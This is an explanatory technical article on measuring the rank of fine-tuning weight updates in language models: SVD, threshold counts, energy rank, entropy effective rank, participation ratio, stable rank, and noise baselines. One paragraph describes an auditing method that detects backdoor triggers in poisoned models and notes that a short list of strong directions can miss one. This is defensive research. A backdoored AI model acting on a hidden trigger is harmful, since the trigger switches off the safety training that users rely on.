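# Choosing a matrix rank measure to describe fine-tuning weight changes

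## What a weight update is and what "low-rank" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, or word fragment, in a text. Most of its parameters are in weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The model turns each token into a list of numbers (an activation vector), multiplies that vector by a weight matrix to get a new vector, and repeats this through dozens of layers. Llama-2-7B, Meta's seven-billion-parameter model from 2023, has more than two hundred such matrices, many with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.

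Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, a stage they call pretraining. Then they fine-tune it, which means that they continue the training on a smaller, selected set of data to give the model a skill or a manner it lacked. The weights shift, usually by small amounts. The weight update is the difference:

ΔW = W(after fine-tuning) − W(before fine-tuning)

Each weight matrix has its own ΔW of the same shape. Anyone can compute it when the weights from before and after fine-tuning are public, even if the developer keeps the training data private. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) give this as their reason for studying updates.

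Alignment training is fine-tuning that aims to make a model follow instructions, suit human preferences and refuse harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict good answers to example prompts, token by token. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, and training makes those with higher scores more likely. The score can come from a second model trained on human preferences or, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes, from a fixed rule that checks whether the answer is right. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that SFT teaches the format of answers, preference training such as DPO mostly shapes style, and RL with checkable answers improves performance in fields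 like mathematics.

Developers often run these stages in sequence. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained their reasoning model by SFT, then DPO, then RL, and released the weights from every stage, so an outsider can compute a separate ΔW for each. Most releases include only the first and last weights, and the difference between them combines all the changes made in between, which can be many. Lambert, for example, describes recipes from 2026 in which developers train several specialist models and then distil them into one.

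### Splitting an update into directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of pieces, each with an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ. Each piece multiplies the component of the activation vector along v by σ and outputs the result along u. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The strengths are called singular values and are listed by convention from largest to smallest, so σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ ...

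Suppose fine-tuning turns a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (−1, 3) into one with rows (5, 1) and (3, 8). The update then has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). To get its singular values by hand, multiply its transpose by the update itself, which gives rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). The eigenvalues of that product are 45 and 5, and their square roots are the singular values, σ1 ≈ 6.71 and σ2 ≈ 2.24. The two pieces are:

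$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\4.5&4.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1.5&-1.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The first piece, with strength 6.71, acts on the part of an input along (1, 1). The second, with strength 2.24, acts on the part along (1, −1). The input (1, 1) gives (3, 9), entirely from the first piece, and the input (1, −1) gives (3, −1), entirely from the second.

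The exact rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. It is also the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to the matrix. The example has rank 2. A matrix's rank cannot exceed the smaller of its two dimensions, and a matrix that reaches this limit has full rank.

Two norms measure the size of an update. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, here 6.71, and is the largest factor by which the update can stretch an input. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here √50 ≈ 7.07. Its square, the energy, also equals the sum of the squared singular values: 9 + 0 + 16 + 25 = 45 + 5 = 50. Each direction i therefore holds a share p_i of the energy, which is its squared singular value divided by the total. The example matrix has full rank, but its first direction holds 90% of the energy and its second holds 10%.

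### LoRA, where the rank is low by construction

In fine-tuning, low rank is best known from a training method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, kept the pretrained matrix fixed and trained two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is the update. For a 4096-by-4096 matrix and a chosen rank r = 8, B is 4096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4096, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers. Full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216, which is 256 times as many. In general, LoRA trains r(m + n) numbers for an m-by-n matrix instead of mn. The product BA has at most r nonzero singular values, whatever the training data.

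Hu and colleagues chose this design because they hypothesized that the change a model needs to adapt has a low "intrinsic rank". On GPT-3, where full rank was as high as 12,288, they found that an r of one or two could be enough. This is evidence of what a constrained update can achieve, but it doesn't show what an unconstrained update looks like. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, including on tasks where both reached the same accuracy. The matrices produced by LoRA had strong new singular directions unlike any in the pretrained matrix. Such directions were almost absent after full fine-tuning.

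The chosen r also describes a LoRA update poorly, because it only sets the update's maximum rank. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping raised r from 1 to the full dimension of the layer in RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model. The update's stable rank, which is its total energy divided by the energy of its strongest direction, grew much more slowly than r and stayed within a narrow range.

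### Why exact rank is useless for full fine-tuning

When fine-tuning can change every weight, almost every update has full or nearly full rank. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured four models trained with DPO or other preference and RL algorithms. The average rank of the updates was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. In the same models, between 68.5% and 81.4% of the individual weights had not changed, to within a tolerance of 0.00001.

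Those two findings are compatible. A 4096-by-4096 update that changes every diagonal entry and nothing else has full rank, yet it alters only 4,096 of nearly 17 million weights, or 0.02%. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that RL updates span almost the whole space available to each matrix and do not reside in a low-rank subspace. The first claim follows from the rank count. The second is less certain, because exact rank counts a direction of negligible strength the same as the strongest one. An update could have almost all its strength in a few directions and still have an exact rank at 99% of the maximum.

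Training raises the rank of an update. Each token in the training data contributes a rank-one gradient to a given matrix, so a few thousand tokens are enough to fill all 4,096 directions. Common optimisers then rescale each entry separately, which breaks up whatever low-rank structure the sum had. Rounding raises the rank too. The first piece in the worked example, with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), has rank one. Adding 0.001 to its top left entry raises the rank to two, although the new singular value is about 0.0007, a ten-thousandth of the first. In a large matrix, random rounding errors add small singular values like this in every direction.

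Exact rank is therefore the same for one strong direction plus rounding error as for pure noise. Researchers instead use measures that either ignore singular values below a cutoff or weight each direction by its strength. Even the figures of 99% depend on a cutoff, because computed singular values are almost never exactly zero. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) points out that Mukherjee and colleagues do not state their cutoff.

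### Four questions behind one phrase

The softer measures can disagree widely about a single matrix. Suppose a 4096-by-4096 update has one direction of strength 100 and 4,095 directions of strength 1. Every direction is in use, so the count is 4,096. The strongest direction holds 10,000 of the 14,095 units of energy, or 71%, which makes the update look close to rank one. Yet keeping 90% of the energy requires 2,687 directions, about two thirds of them. All of these figures are correct because "Is the update low-rank?" can mean several different questions, at least four of which appear in the literature.

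A count measures **how many directions the update touches**. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on 10,000 instruction examples and found that 97% of the updates' singular values were at least a hundredth of the largest. Altaf's short answer is that fine-tuning in general touches "almost all" directions.

**How unevenly is the energy spread?** In those same updates, the strongest direction held 4.2% of the energy on average, compared with 0.6% in random matrices of the same shapes. Altaf's answer to this question is "very". The two answers don't conflict, because an update can touch nearly every direction and still spread its energy unevenly, as the imaginary one above does.

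**How many directions does the behaviour depend on?** This can't be calculated from ΔW alone, because the update's effect on the model's output depends on ΔW multiplied by the activation vectors it receives. If the inputs to the 2-by-2 example nearly always lay along (1, −1), the direction with 10% of the energy would produce nearly all of the update's effect, and deleting it as negligible would largely undo the fine-tuning. Finding the number of directions requires removing some and running the model.

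Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, show how much the answer to this question may differ from the answers to the first two. They continued the pretraining of Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of code, training all the weights. In the 4096-by-4096 attention matrix they examined most closely, the original and fine-tuned weights each needed about 2,000 directions to hold 90% of their energy, and the singular values of the update declined in a similar way. After only the first 250 million tokens, the updates already needed 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical LoRA run allows. The researchers cautioned that rebuilding a weight matrix may take a higher rank than the task needs, and that instruction tuning, which they did not analyse in this way, might give lower figures.

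**How few parameters could have learned it?** The finished matrix can't answer this question. A researcher has to restrict the number of trainable parameters, train again, and see how small the number can get before performance drops. LoRA with a small r is one such restriction. Another is training in a random subspace, which gives the intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of parameters in such a subspace that reaches a set share of full performance. This number can be low even when all the other measures are high, because many different updates can produce much the same behaviour and full fine-tuning has no particular reason to settle on the most economical of them. The high-rank updates reported by Biderman and colleagues show that full fine-tuning does not typically find a low-rank solution, but they do not rule out that one exists.

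### What depends on the answer

The largest claim based on these measurements is that alignment is shallow, meaning that it teaches a model a style of answering and leaves its knowledge and abilities unchanged (the superficial alignment hypothesis). This is a claim about behaviour, so it depends on the third question, while a rank computed from singular values answers only the first or the second. Using a low-rank weight change as evidence that alignment is shallow therefore also requires an experiment on the running model.

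Compression needs a different number. Storing k directions of a 4096-by-4096 update takes about 8,193 × k numbers, because each direction requires two vectors of 4,096 entries and one singular value. Twenty directions take up about 1% of the space of the full matrix. Two thousand, roughly what Biderman and colleagues needed for 90% of the energy, take up 98%, so compression saves almost nothing. Whether low-rank compression is worthwhile therefore depends on how much of the energy the model can lose before its behaviour suffers. A developer who edits an update by shrinking its weak directions, hoping to improve the model, must likewise decide which directions count as weak. Some published edits take that cutoff directly from a rank measure.

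Auditors want to know which directions to look at. Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer, record how closely the model's activations line up with them on ordinary text, and flag any input that falls outside the usual range. In tests on models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch off a model's safety training, the method caught between 93% and 100% of the uses of the trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless inputs. So a short list of strong directions can give an auditor much of the information they need, even when the update would be counted as full rank. A list that is too short can miss useful directions, though. In one poisoned model, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix.

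## Measures computed from the singular values

Five measures are common in work on weight updates, and each reduces an update's singular values to one number. Depending on the measure and its settings, a hypothetical 1,000-by-1,000 update with one singular value of 20 and 999 singular values of 1 can have a measured rank anywhere from 1 to 1,000. Its singular values add up to 1,019, and its total energy, the sum of their squares, is 400 + 999 = 1,399. The strongest direction holds 28.6% of the energy, and each of the others holds 0.07%.

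### Counting directions

The threshold count is the number of singular values at or above a cutoff, which researchers usually set as a fraction c of the largest one:

$$\text{threshold count} = \#\{\,i : \sigma_i \ge c\,\sigma_1\}$$

Altaf uses c = 0.01, which puts the cutoff in the example at 0.2, and all 1,000 singular values exceed it. With c = 0.1 the cutoff is 2, and only one does. The count drops from 1,000 to 1 at c = 0.05, because the weak directions are a twentieth as strong as the strongest. The singular values of real updates decline more gradually, but the choice of cutoff can still change the count a great deal. For Altaf's instruction fine-tune of SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, the count was 95% of the maximum with c = 0.01 and 46% with c = 0.1.

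The threshold count is the lowest rank at which a matrix can approximate the update with a worst error below the cutoff, measured over inputs of length 1. This is because keeping only the k strongest directions of the update gives a worst error equal to the next singular value, σ_{k+1}, and no other matrix of rank k has a smaller one. The count suits someone who knows how large an error the model tolerates, but otherwise the cutoff is arbitrary.

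Many researchers never choose a cutoff, because their software has a default. The rank functions in NumPy and PyTorch, two widely used Python libraries, count singular values above

$$\sigma_1 \times \max(m,n) \times \varepsilon$$

where m and n are the matrix's dimensions and ε is the machine precision, the gap between 1 and the next larger number that the format can store. For 32-bit numbers ε is 2⁻²³, about 0.00000012. A 4096-wide matrix therefore gets a cutoff of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, times σ1. That is twenty times lower than Altaf's cutoff, and a direction with a thousandth of the top strength counts in full. In 64-bit numbers the cutoff falls to about 10⁻¹² times σ1, so converting an update to the more precise format before calling the function can raise its rank. The default exists to filter out rounding errors made while computing the singular values. It has nothing to do with how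 strong a direction must be to affect a language model.

The energy rank is the smallest number of top directions that together hold a set share of the energy:

$$k_{0.9} = \min\{\,k : p_1 + \dots + p_k \ge 0.9\,\}$$

In the example, 90% of the energy is 1,259.1. The strongest direction contributes 400 and each further direction contributes 1, so covering the remaining 859.1 requires another 860 directions, and the energy rank is 861.

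Energy rank also corresponds to an error, measured in the Frobenius norm. At a 90% threshold, it is the lowest rank at which a matrix can approximate the update with an error of at most √0.1, or about 32%, of the update's norm. This is a looser standard than "90%" suggests. Energy rank is the natural measure for planning compression, provided that tests show the model still works with an error of that size.

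For a matrix with 1,000 singular values, the energy rank at a 90% threshold is at most 900, which occurs when all the singular values are equal. The example's 861 is therefore 96% of the maximum. The energy rank also depends on the chosen share of energy. For the example, it is 1 at 28%, 301 at 50%, and 931 at 95%. It also doesn't show how the energy is spread among the directions it counts. A matrix with 956 equal singular values, and so no dominant direction, also has an energy rank of 861 at 90%.

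### Equivalent numbers of equal directions

Entropy effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank are based on a different idea, effective dimensionality. Del Giudice (2020), a tutorial on the subject, describes this as summarising a set of variables by an equivalent number of independent dimensions with equal variance. If a weight update has a participation ratio of 12, its energy is as concentrated, by that formula, as it would be in 12 equally strong directions. The number of directions that stand out can be different. In the example, the participation ratio is 12.2, but only one direction stands out.

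Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, introduced the entropy effective rank for signal processing, where engineers often search for the settings at which a matrix loses rank. Exact rank changes only in whole steps, which defeats search methods that follow a slope. Roy and Vetterli wanted a version that changes smoothly. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, so that the results add up to one, and take the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

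$$q_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big)$$

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a set of shares is spread. It is 0 when one share makes up the whole total and ln k when there are k equal shares. Its exponential, the entropy effective rank, is therefore 1 in the first case and k in the second. The entropy effective rank always lies between 1 and the exact rank, and equals the exact rank only when all the nonzero singular values are the same.

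For the example, each weak direction has a share of 1/1,019 and the strong one has 20/1,019. The entropy simplifies to

$$\ln 1019 - \tfrac{20}{1019}\ln 20 \approx 6.927 - 0.059 = 6.868$$

and the exponential of 6.868 is 961. The strong direction lowers the result by only 4%, because it has just 2% of the sum of the singular values despite having 28.6% of the energy. Even extreme concentration may not produce a low value. If the top singular value were 200 instead of 20, that direction would hold 97.6% of the energy, and the entropy effective rank would still be 495. The energy rank would be 1.

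Roy and Vetterli interpreted their measure using a theorem that L. L. Campbell published in 1960. The interpretation considers products of R random vectors, each with M coordinates and variance σ_i along each direction i. Each product has M^R coefficients, but as R grows, about erank^R of them are enough to describe the product with an error that approaches zero. The entropy effective rank is therefore the average number of significant dimensions that each vector contributes.

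This interpretation treats singular values as variances, which is awkward for a weight update. If the inputs to an update vary equally in every direction, the variance of its output along direction i is σ_i², not σ_i. Campbell's theorem then leads to the entropy of the energy shares p_i. In the example that entropy is

$$\ln 1399 - \tfrac{400}{1399}\ln 400 \approx 7.244 - 1.713 = 5.530$$

and its exponential is 252, about a quarter of the 961 that the unsquared version gives. Squaring turns a strength ratio of 20 to 1 into an energy ratio of 400 to 1. The version with squares can therefore never exceed the version without them. Both are smooth and need no cutoff, and both use the whole list of singular values. The squared version responds much more to a few strong directions.

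The participation ratio is one divided by the sum of the squared energy shares:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}$$

The sum in the first denominator is the probability that two units of energy, drawn at random with replacement, belong to the same direction. With n equal directions, the probability is 1/n and the participation ratio is n. In the example, the participation ratio is 1,399² / (160,000 + 999) = 1,957,201 / 160,999, or 12.2. The strong direction accounts for over 99% of the denominator. Since the sum of fourth powers equals the energy of ΔWᵀΔW, a researcher can compute the participation ratio without finding any singular values, which saves time on large models.

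*Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) uses the participation ratio, compares it with the exponential of the entropy of the same shares, and concludes that they describe effective dimensionality in similar ways. The participation ratio is never the larger of the two, and they are equal when all the nonzero shares are equal. The paper's conclusion is reasonable for many spectra, but not for one strong direction on top of a long flat tail. In the example, the participation ratio is 12.2 and the exponential of the entropy is 252.

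Stable rank, the total energy divided by that of the strongest direction, goes furthest in weighting the top:

$$\text{sr} = \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}{\|\Delta W\|_2^2} = \frac{1}{p_1}$$

For the example, this is 1,399/400, or about 3.5, which means the update has as much energy as 3.5 directions that are each as strong as its strongest one. The value ranges from 1 to the exact rank.

Rudelson and Vershynin (2007), in *Sampling from large matrices*, used the stable rank to calculate how many rows to sample from a huge matrix to approximate it. This number grows slightly faster than the stable rank and does not depend separately on the matrix's size. Their result allows an added error equal to a chosen fraction of σ1. In the example, a fraction of 10% allows an added error of 2, which is larger than any singular value in the tail. A low stable rank therefore guarantees that a small sample of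 rows is enough only if it is acceptable to lose directions much weaker than the strongest.

Rudelson and Vershynin recommend stable rank because, unlike exact rank, it changes little when the matrix changes little. In the 2-by-2 example from the previous section, the change of 0.001 raises the exact rank from one to two but adds only a hundred-millionth to the stable rank.

Stable rank has the weakness of depending heavily on a single direction. Removing the strongest direction from the 1,000-value example raises the stable rank from 3.5 to 999. Altaf therefore also reports the stable rank of each update without its top direction. Stable rank also does not reflect how the remaining energy is distributed. A matrix with only four directions, three of strength 20 and one of strength 14.1, has the same stable rank of 3.5 as the example, which has 1,000 directions.

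### The Rényi family

Exact rank, participation ratio and stable rank are cases of one formula. It comes from the mathematician Alfréd Rényi's generalisation of Shannon entropy and has a setting α, the order:

$$R_\alpha = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

At order 0, each nonzero share adds 1 to the sum, so the result is the exact rank. At order 2, the outer exponent is −1, which gives the participation ratio. As α grows without limit, the largest share dominates the sum, which approaches p1^α. The outer exponent turns this into p1^{α/(1−α)}, which approaches 1/p1, the stable rank, because α/(1−α) approaches −1. At order 1, the outer exponent is undefined, but as α approaches 1 from either side, the result approaches the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the energy shares.

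Thépaut and Verzelen (2021), in *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix*, connect the formula to a measure from ecology, where the shares belong to species and the result is an effective number of species. A forest with one common tree and 999 rare ones has a thousand species or only a few, depending on how much the rare ones count. Thépaut and Verzelen apply the formula both to the singular values and to their squares. For the example the results are:

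| Order α | Shares of σ² (energy) | Shares of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 252 | 961 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 742 |
| ∞ | 3.5 | 51 |

Roy and Vetterli's entropy effective rank is the order 1 measure in the right-hand column, while participation ratio and stable rank are in the middle column. Comparing entropy effective rank with stable rank therefore changes both the order and whether the singular values are squared. The 51 at the bottom right is the sum of the singular values divided by the largest. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers, 2022) uses this ratio as an effective rank and shows that, for any matrix, it lies between the stable rank and the entropy effective rank, which are 3.5 and 961 here.

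The threshold count is the order-0 measure with a cutoff added. The energy rank is outside the family and has no fixed place in the ordering. In the example it is 861, between the entropy of σ² (252) and the entropy of σ (961). If the top singular value were 200, the energy rank would be 1, below every measure in the family.

Within either column, the values never increase as the order rises. Each value is one divided by an average of the directions' shares of the total energy, with each share weighted by its own size. In the example, the share of 0.286 gets a weight of 28.6%, and the shares of 0.0007 together get the rest. Only the kind of average changes with the order. Order 0 uses the harmonic mean, order 1 the geometric mean, order 2 the arithmetic mean, and infinite order the maximum. For positive numbers, each of these is at least as large as the one before it, so one divided by it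 never increases. They are all equal only if every nonzero share is the same, and then every order gives the exact rank.

The fall from 1,000 to 3.5 is therefore not evidence of hidden structure. Any matrix with unequal nonzero singular values shows a fall, including a random matrix. Reporting that an update has full exact rank but a much lower stable rank shows only that its singular values differ. Altaf makes the same point and instead compares each measure with its value on a random matrix of the same shape.

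The family also limits how far some measures can disagree. The participation ratio cannot exceed the square of the stable rank, because the sum of squared shares is at least p1². In the example, the limit is 12.23 and the participation ratio is 12.16. A stable rank of 3.5 therefore means that the participation ratio is between 3.5 and about 12.2. Stable rank sets no upper limit on the order-1 measures. A longer tail of weaker directions with the same total energy would leave the stable rank at 3.5 but raise both entropy measures.

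### Scaling, rotating and adding updates

Multiplying an update by a constant multiplies all its singular values by the same constant. The shares stay the same and a relative cutoff scales with σ1, so none of the values above would change. This is useful because updates differ greatly in size. In Altaf's runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the DPO updates had about an eighth the norm of the instruction-tuning update.

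With an absolute cutoff, the threshold count depends on the scale of the matrix. The example has one singular value of 20 and 999 of 1, so a cutoff of 1.5 gives a count of 1. Doubling every entry of the matrix changes the singular values to one 40 and 999 twos, which raises the count to 1,000 even though their relative sizes are unchanged. A longer training run or a higher learning rate could produce the same kind of jump.

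Gurung and Campbell (2025) use an absolute cutoff in *Hyperadapt*, which proposes a fine-tuning method that only rescales the rows and columns of each pretrained matrix. To show that the resulting updates have high rank, they count singular values of at least 0.01, whatever the size of the update. By this count, most updates were near full rank, but those to the query and output matrices, two of the four in each attention layer, had lower rank. Those updates may use fewer directions or may just be smaller, and the count alone doesn't distinguish these cases. The comparison with LoRA in the same experiment is more reliable, because a LoRA update's count can't exceed r at any cutoff.

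Because these measures don't depend on scale, a negligible update and a drastic one can have identical values, so a report of any of them should include the norm of the update. The measures also don't depend on the directions of the singular vectors. Roy and Vetterli prove that rotating a matrix leaves its entropy effective rank unchanged, and the same holds for every measure that uses only singular values. Randomly rotating the output directions of a useful update would very probably ruin its effect, but all five measures would stay the same.

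These measures can also give unexpected results when updates from successive training stages are added. The exact rank of a sum is never more than the sum of the exact ranks. Roy and Vetterli prove the same rule for their measure when both matrices are symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and leave open whether it holds in general. The running example, a diagonal matrix with entries 20, 1, 1, ..., 1, shows that it does not. Adding a matrix whose only nonzero entry is −19, in the top left corner, gives a matrix with 1,000 equal singular values. The entropy effective ranks of the two matrices are 961 and 1, but their sum has an entropy effective rank of 1,000. The stable rank goes from 3.5 to 1,000. A later training stage that partly undoes one strong change from an earlier stage can therefore make the combined update look far more spread out than the update from either stage alone.

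### One name for several measures

Papers use "effective rank" for more than one measure. Roy and Vetterli use it for the entropy of σ, as do Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, which tracks LoRA updates during preference training. *It's the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026), which analyses brain-connectivity data, uses almost the same formula but applies it to the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. Those eigenvalues are the squared singular values of the centred data matrix, divided by a constant, so the result is the entropy of σ². On the 1,000-value example, the σ version gives 961 and the σ² version gives 252.

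*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) uses "effective rank" to mean an energy rank with a share of 95%, which would be 931. Thépaut and Verzelen note that in probability theory the term is also used for the trace of a matrix (the sum of its eigenvalues) divided by its largest eigenvalue, where the matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. For a weight update, the eigenvalues can be replaced by the singular values, which gives 51, or by their squares, which gives the stable rank, 3.5.

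Some papers, such as *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks*, define the entropy measure using eigenvalues and credit that definition to Roy and Vetterli. Eigenvalues and singular values are the same for a covariance matrix but usually differ for a weight update. For example, the 2-by-2 update with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has eigenvalues 3 and 5 but singular values 6.71 and 2.24, so the entropy formula gives 1.94 with the eigenvalues and 1.75 with the singular values. An update that is not square has no eigenvalues.

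"Numerical rank" is no safer. It usually means a threshold count, but Rudelson and Vershynin use it for what others now call stable rank. Magen and Zouzias (2010), in *Low Rank Matrix-valued Chernoff Bounds and Approximate Matrix Multiplication*, refer to rank and stable rank together as "intrinsic dimensionality". That is easy to confuse with intrinsic dimension, which requires retraining the model. Before comparing two published figures, a reader has to look up both formulas:

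| Formula | Value for the example | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| number of σ_i ≥ 0.01 σ1 | 1,000 | threshold count, numerical rank |
| exponential entropy of σ | 961 | entropy effective rank, effective rank |
| smallest k holding 90% of energy | 861 | energy rank, effective rank |
| exponential entropy of σ² | 252 | effective rank |
| 1 / Σ p_i² | 12.2 | participation ratio |
| 1 / p1 | 3.5 | stable rank, numerical rank, effective rank |

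### From one matrix to a whole model

Papers that give one figure for a whole model combine the values of hundreds of matrices. Altaf divides each value by the maximum rank of its matrix and takes the mean over all attention and feed-forward matrices, leaving out the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back. Zhang and colleagues report the median without dividing by maximum rank. A few matrices with widely spread singular values can strongly affect a mean, and a median doesn't reveal when a handful of matrices have very concentrated ones.

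Dividing by the maximum rank makes matrices of different sizes easier to compare. Thibeault and colleagues explain why some such ratio is necessary. They call an effective rank "low" if it grows more slowly than the matrix does, but this test can't be applied to a single matrix of fixed size. For such a matrix, we can only say how low the effective rank is as a fraction of the dimension. This fraction can mislead, though. Two updates with a stable rank of 10 both have a tenth of their energy in the strongest direction. If one has a maximum rank of 128 and the other of 4,096, their fractions are 0.078 and 0.0024, and the larger one appears about thirty times as concentrated.

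The divisor also varies between papers. Gurung and Campbell divide by the rank of the pretrained matrix, which makes little difference as long as that matrix has nearly full rank. The choice matters more for LoRA, because an update with r = 32 in a 4,096-wide matrix can never exceed 0.008 of the maximum rank, however evenly it uses its 32 directions. Dividing by r better shows how the training used the capacity it had. Nakamura measures differences in activations, not weights, and divides by the width of the activation vectors. For Llama-3.1-8B, 12 directions out of 4,096 gives 0.3%. But the matrix contained differences for only 200 prompts, so its rank could not exceed 200, and 12 out of 200 is 6%.

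The order of averaging and inverting also matters. If two matrices have stable ranks of 2 and 50, their mean stable rank is 26. Their strongest directions hold 50% and 2% of the energy, so averaging these shares first gives 26%, and inverting that gives a stable rank of 3.8. Both calculations are legitimate summaries. Altaf's instruction fine-tune of Qwen2.5-0.5B shows a similar gap. Its average top share of 4.2% would suggest a stable rank of about 24, or under 3% of the 896 directions available in most of its matrices, but the average stable rank was 9.7% of the maximum. Single averages also hide differences between kinds of matrix. In the same update, stable rank averaged 3% of the maximum in the query matrices and 25% in the value matrices of the same attention layers.

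## How noise and matrix shape move each measure

Part of the gap between the query matrices (3%) and the value matrices (25%) comes from their shapes and would exist even if both updates were pure noise. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the query matrices are 896 by 896 and the value matrices are 128 by 896. Random matrices of those shapes have stable ranks of about 25% and 53% of the maximum, respectively. A rank measure therefore needs a noise baseline, which is its value on a random matrix of the same shape. For most of the measures, this baseline can be derived mathematically.

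### The singular values of pure noise

Take an m-by-n matrix whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. An input of length 1 produces m outputs, each typically of size s, so the output has a length of about s√m. Some inputs get stretched more than this by chance, and searching all n input dimensions for the luckiest one adds about s√n. The largest singular value is therefore close to

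$$\sigma_1 \approx s(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})$$

This value is called the noise edge. The smallest singular value is close to the difference, s|√m − √n|. The Marchenko–Pastur law, from 1967, describes how the rest are distributed in between. If m is the shorter side, β = m/n and x is a squared singular value divided by s²n, the density of x is

$$f(x)=\frac{\sqrt{(b-x)(x-a)}}{2\pi\beta x},\qquad a=(1-\sqrt\beta)^2,\quad b=(1+\sqrt\beta)^2$$

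and zero outside the range from a to b. For a square matrix, as Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, point out, it is easier to look at the singular values themselves, whose histogram has the shape of a quarter circle running from 0 to 2s√n. The law is exact only for infinitely large matrices, but it is already accurate at the sizes found in language models. The formula puts the edge of a 1000-by-1000 matrix with s = 1 at 63.2, and a typical random draw has a top singular value of about 63.0, give or take 0.3.

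The noise value of stable rank follows directly. The total energy is about s²mn, and dividing by the square of the top singular value gives

$$\text{stable rank of noise}\approx\frac{mn}{(\sqrt m+\sqrt n)^2}$$

The noise level s cancels out of the stable rank, which is n/4 for a square noise matrix, a quarter of the maximum. The participation ratio of noise is mn/(m + n), which is half the maximum for a square matrix. The other three measures come from integrating over the quarter-circle distribution of a square noise matrix's singular values. For a 1000-by-1000 noise matrix, the threshold count at 1% of σ1 is 987, the entropy effective rank is 805 and the energy rank at 90% is 510.

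So a stable rank of 250 in a matrix of this size is no sign of concentration.

### Why values from different shapes cannot be compared raw

The singular values of an oblong noise matrix lie closer together than those of a square one. In a 128-by-896 noise matrix they run from about 18.6s to 41.2s, so the largest is only a little over twice the smallest. In an 896-by-896 matrix they run from nearly 0 to 59.9s. A narrower range makes every effective rank a larger share of its maximum. For stable rank the share is 1/(1 + √β)², which rises from a quarter for a square matrix towards 1 for a very long, thin one. For the participation ratio it is 1/(1 + β).

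The weight matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B come in three shapes, if a matrix and its transpose count as one:

| Shape | Stable rank of noise | Share of maximum | Participation ratio of noise | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 896 × 896 (query, output) | 224 | 0.250 | 448 | 0.500 |
| 128 × 896 (key, value) | 67 | 0.527 | 112 | 0.875 |
| 4864 × 896 (feed-forward) | 439 | 0.490 | 757 | 0.844 |

Altaf checked the stable ranks by subtracting two independent random initialisations of the model from each other. The measured shares were between 0.251 and 0.536, and each was within 0.01 of the formula's value. All were slightly high, as expected, because the top singular value of a finite matrix tends to fall just short of the edge.

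Neither raw stable rank nor its share of the maximum is comparable across these shapes. Feed-forward noise looks more than six times as spread out as key or value noise by raw stable rank, while key and value noise looks twice as spread out as query noise by share of the maximum. Dividing each update's stable rank by that of noise with the same shape removes this effect. Altaf's query updates then have 13% of the stable rank of noise, and the value updates have 47%. The value updates are still less concentrated, but by a factor of less than four, compared with nearly eight for the uncorrected shares.

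Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, found the same problem in a different measure. Some researchers judge how well a layer has been trained by how slowly the large eigenvalues of WᵀW tail off. An oblong layer, such as the 512-by-100 final layer of the image classifier ResNet-18, has a narrower spectrum however well it is trained, so this test can make it look poorly trained. Hu, Goel and colleagues correct for this by cutting every matrix into overlapping blocks with the same ratio of height to width and pooling the blocks' eigenvalues. When they used the corrected measure to decide how many weights to remove from each layer of LLaMA-7B, the pruned model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was up to 17.3% lower than with the previous best method, so the shape effect is large enough to matter in practice. For stable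 rank and participation ratio, though, dividing by the noise value is simpler and doesn't require splitting the matrix.

### One real direction in a noisy matrix

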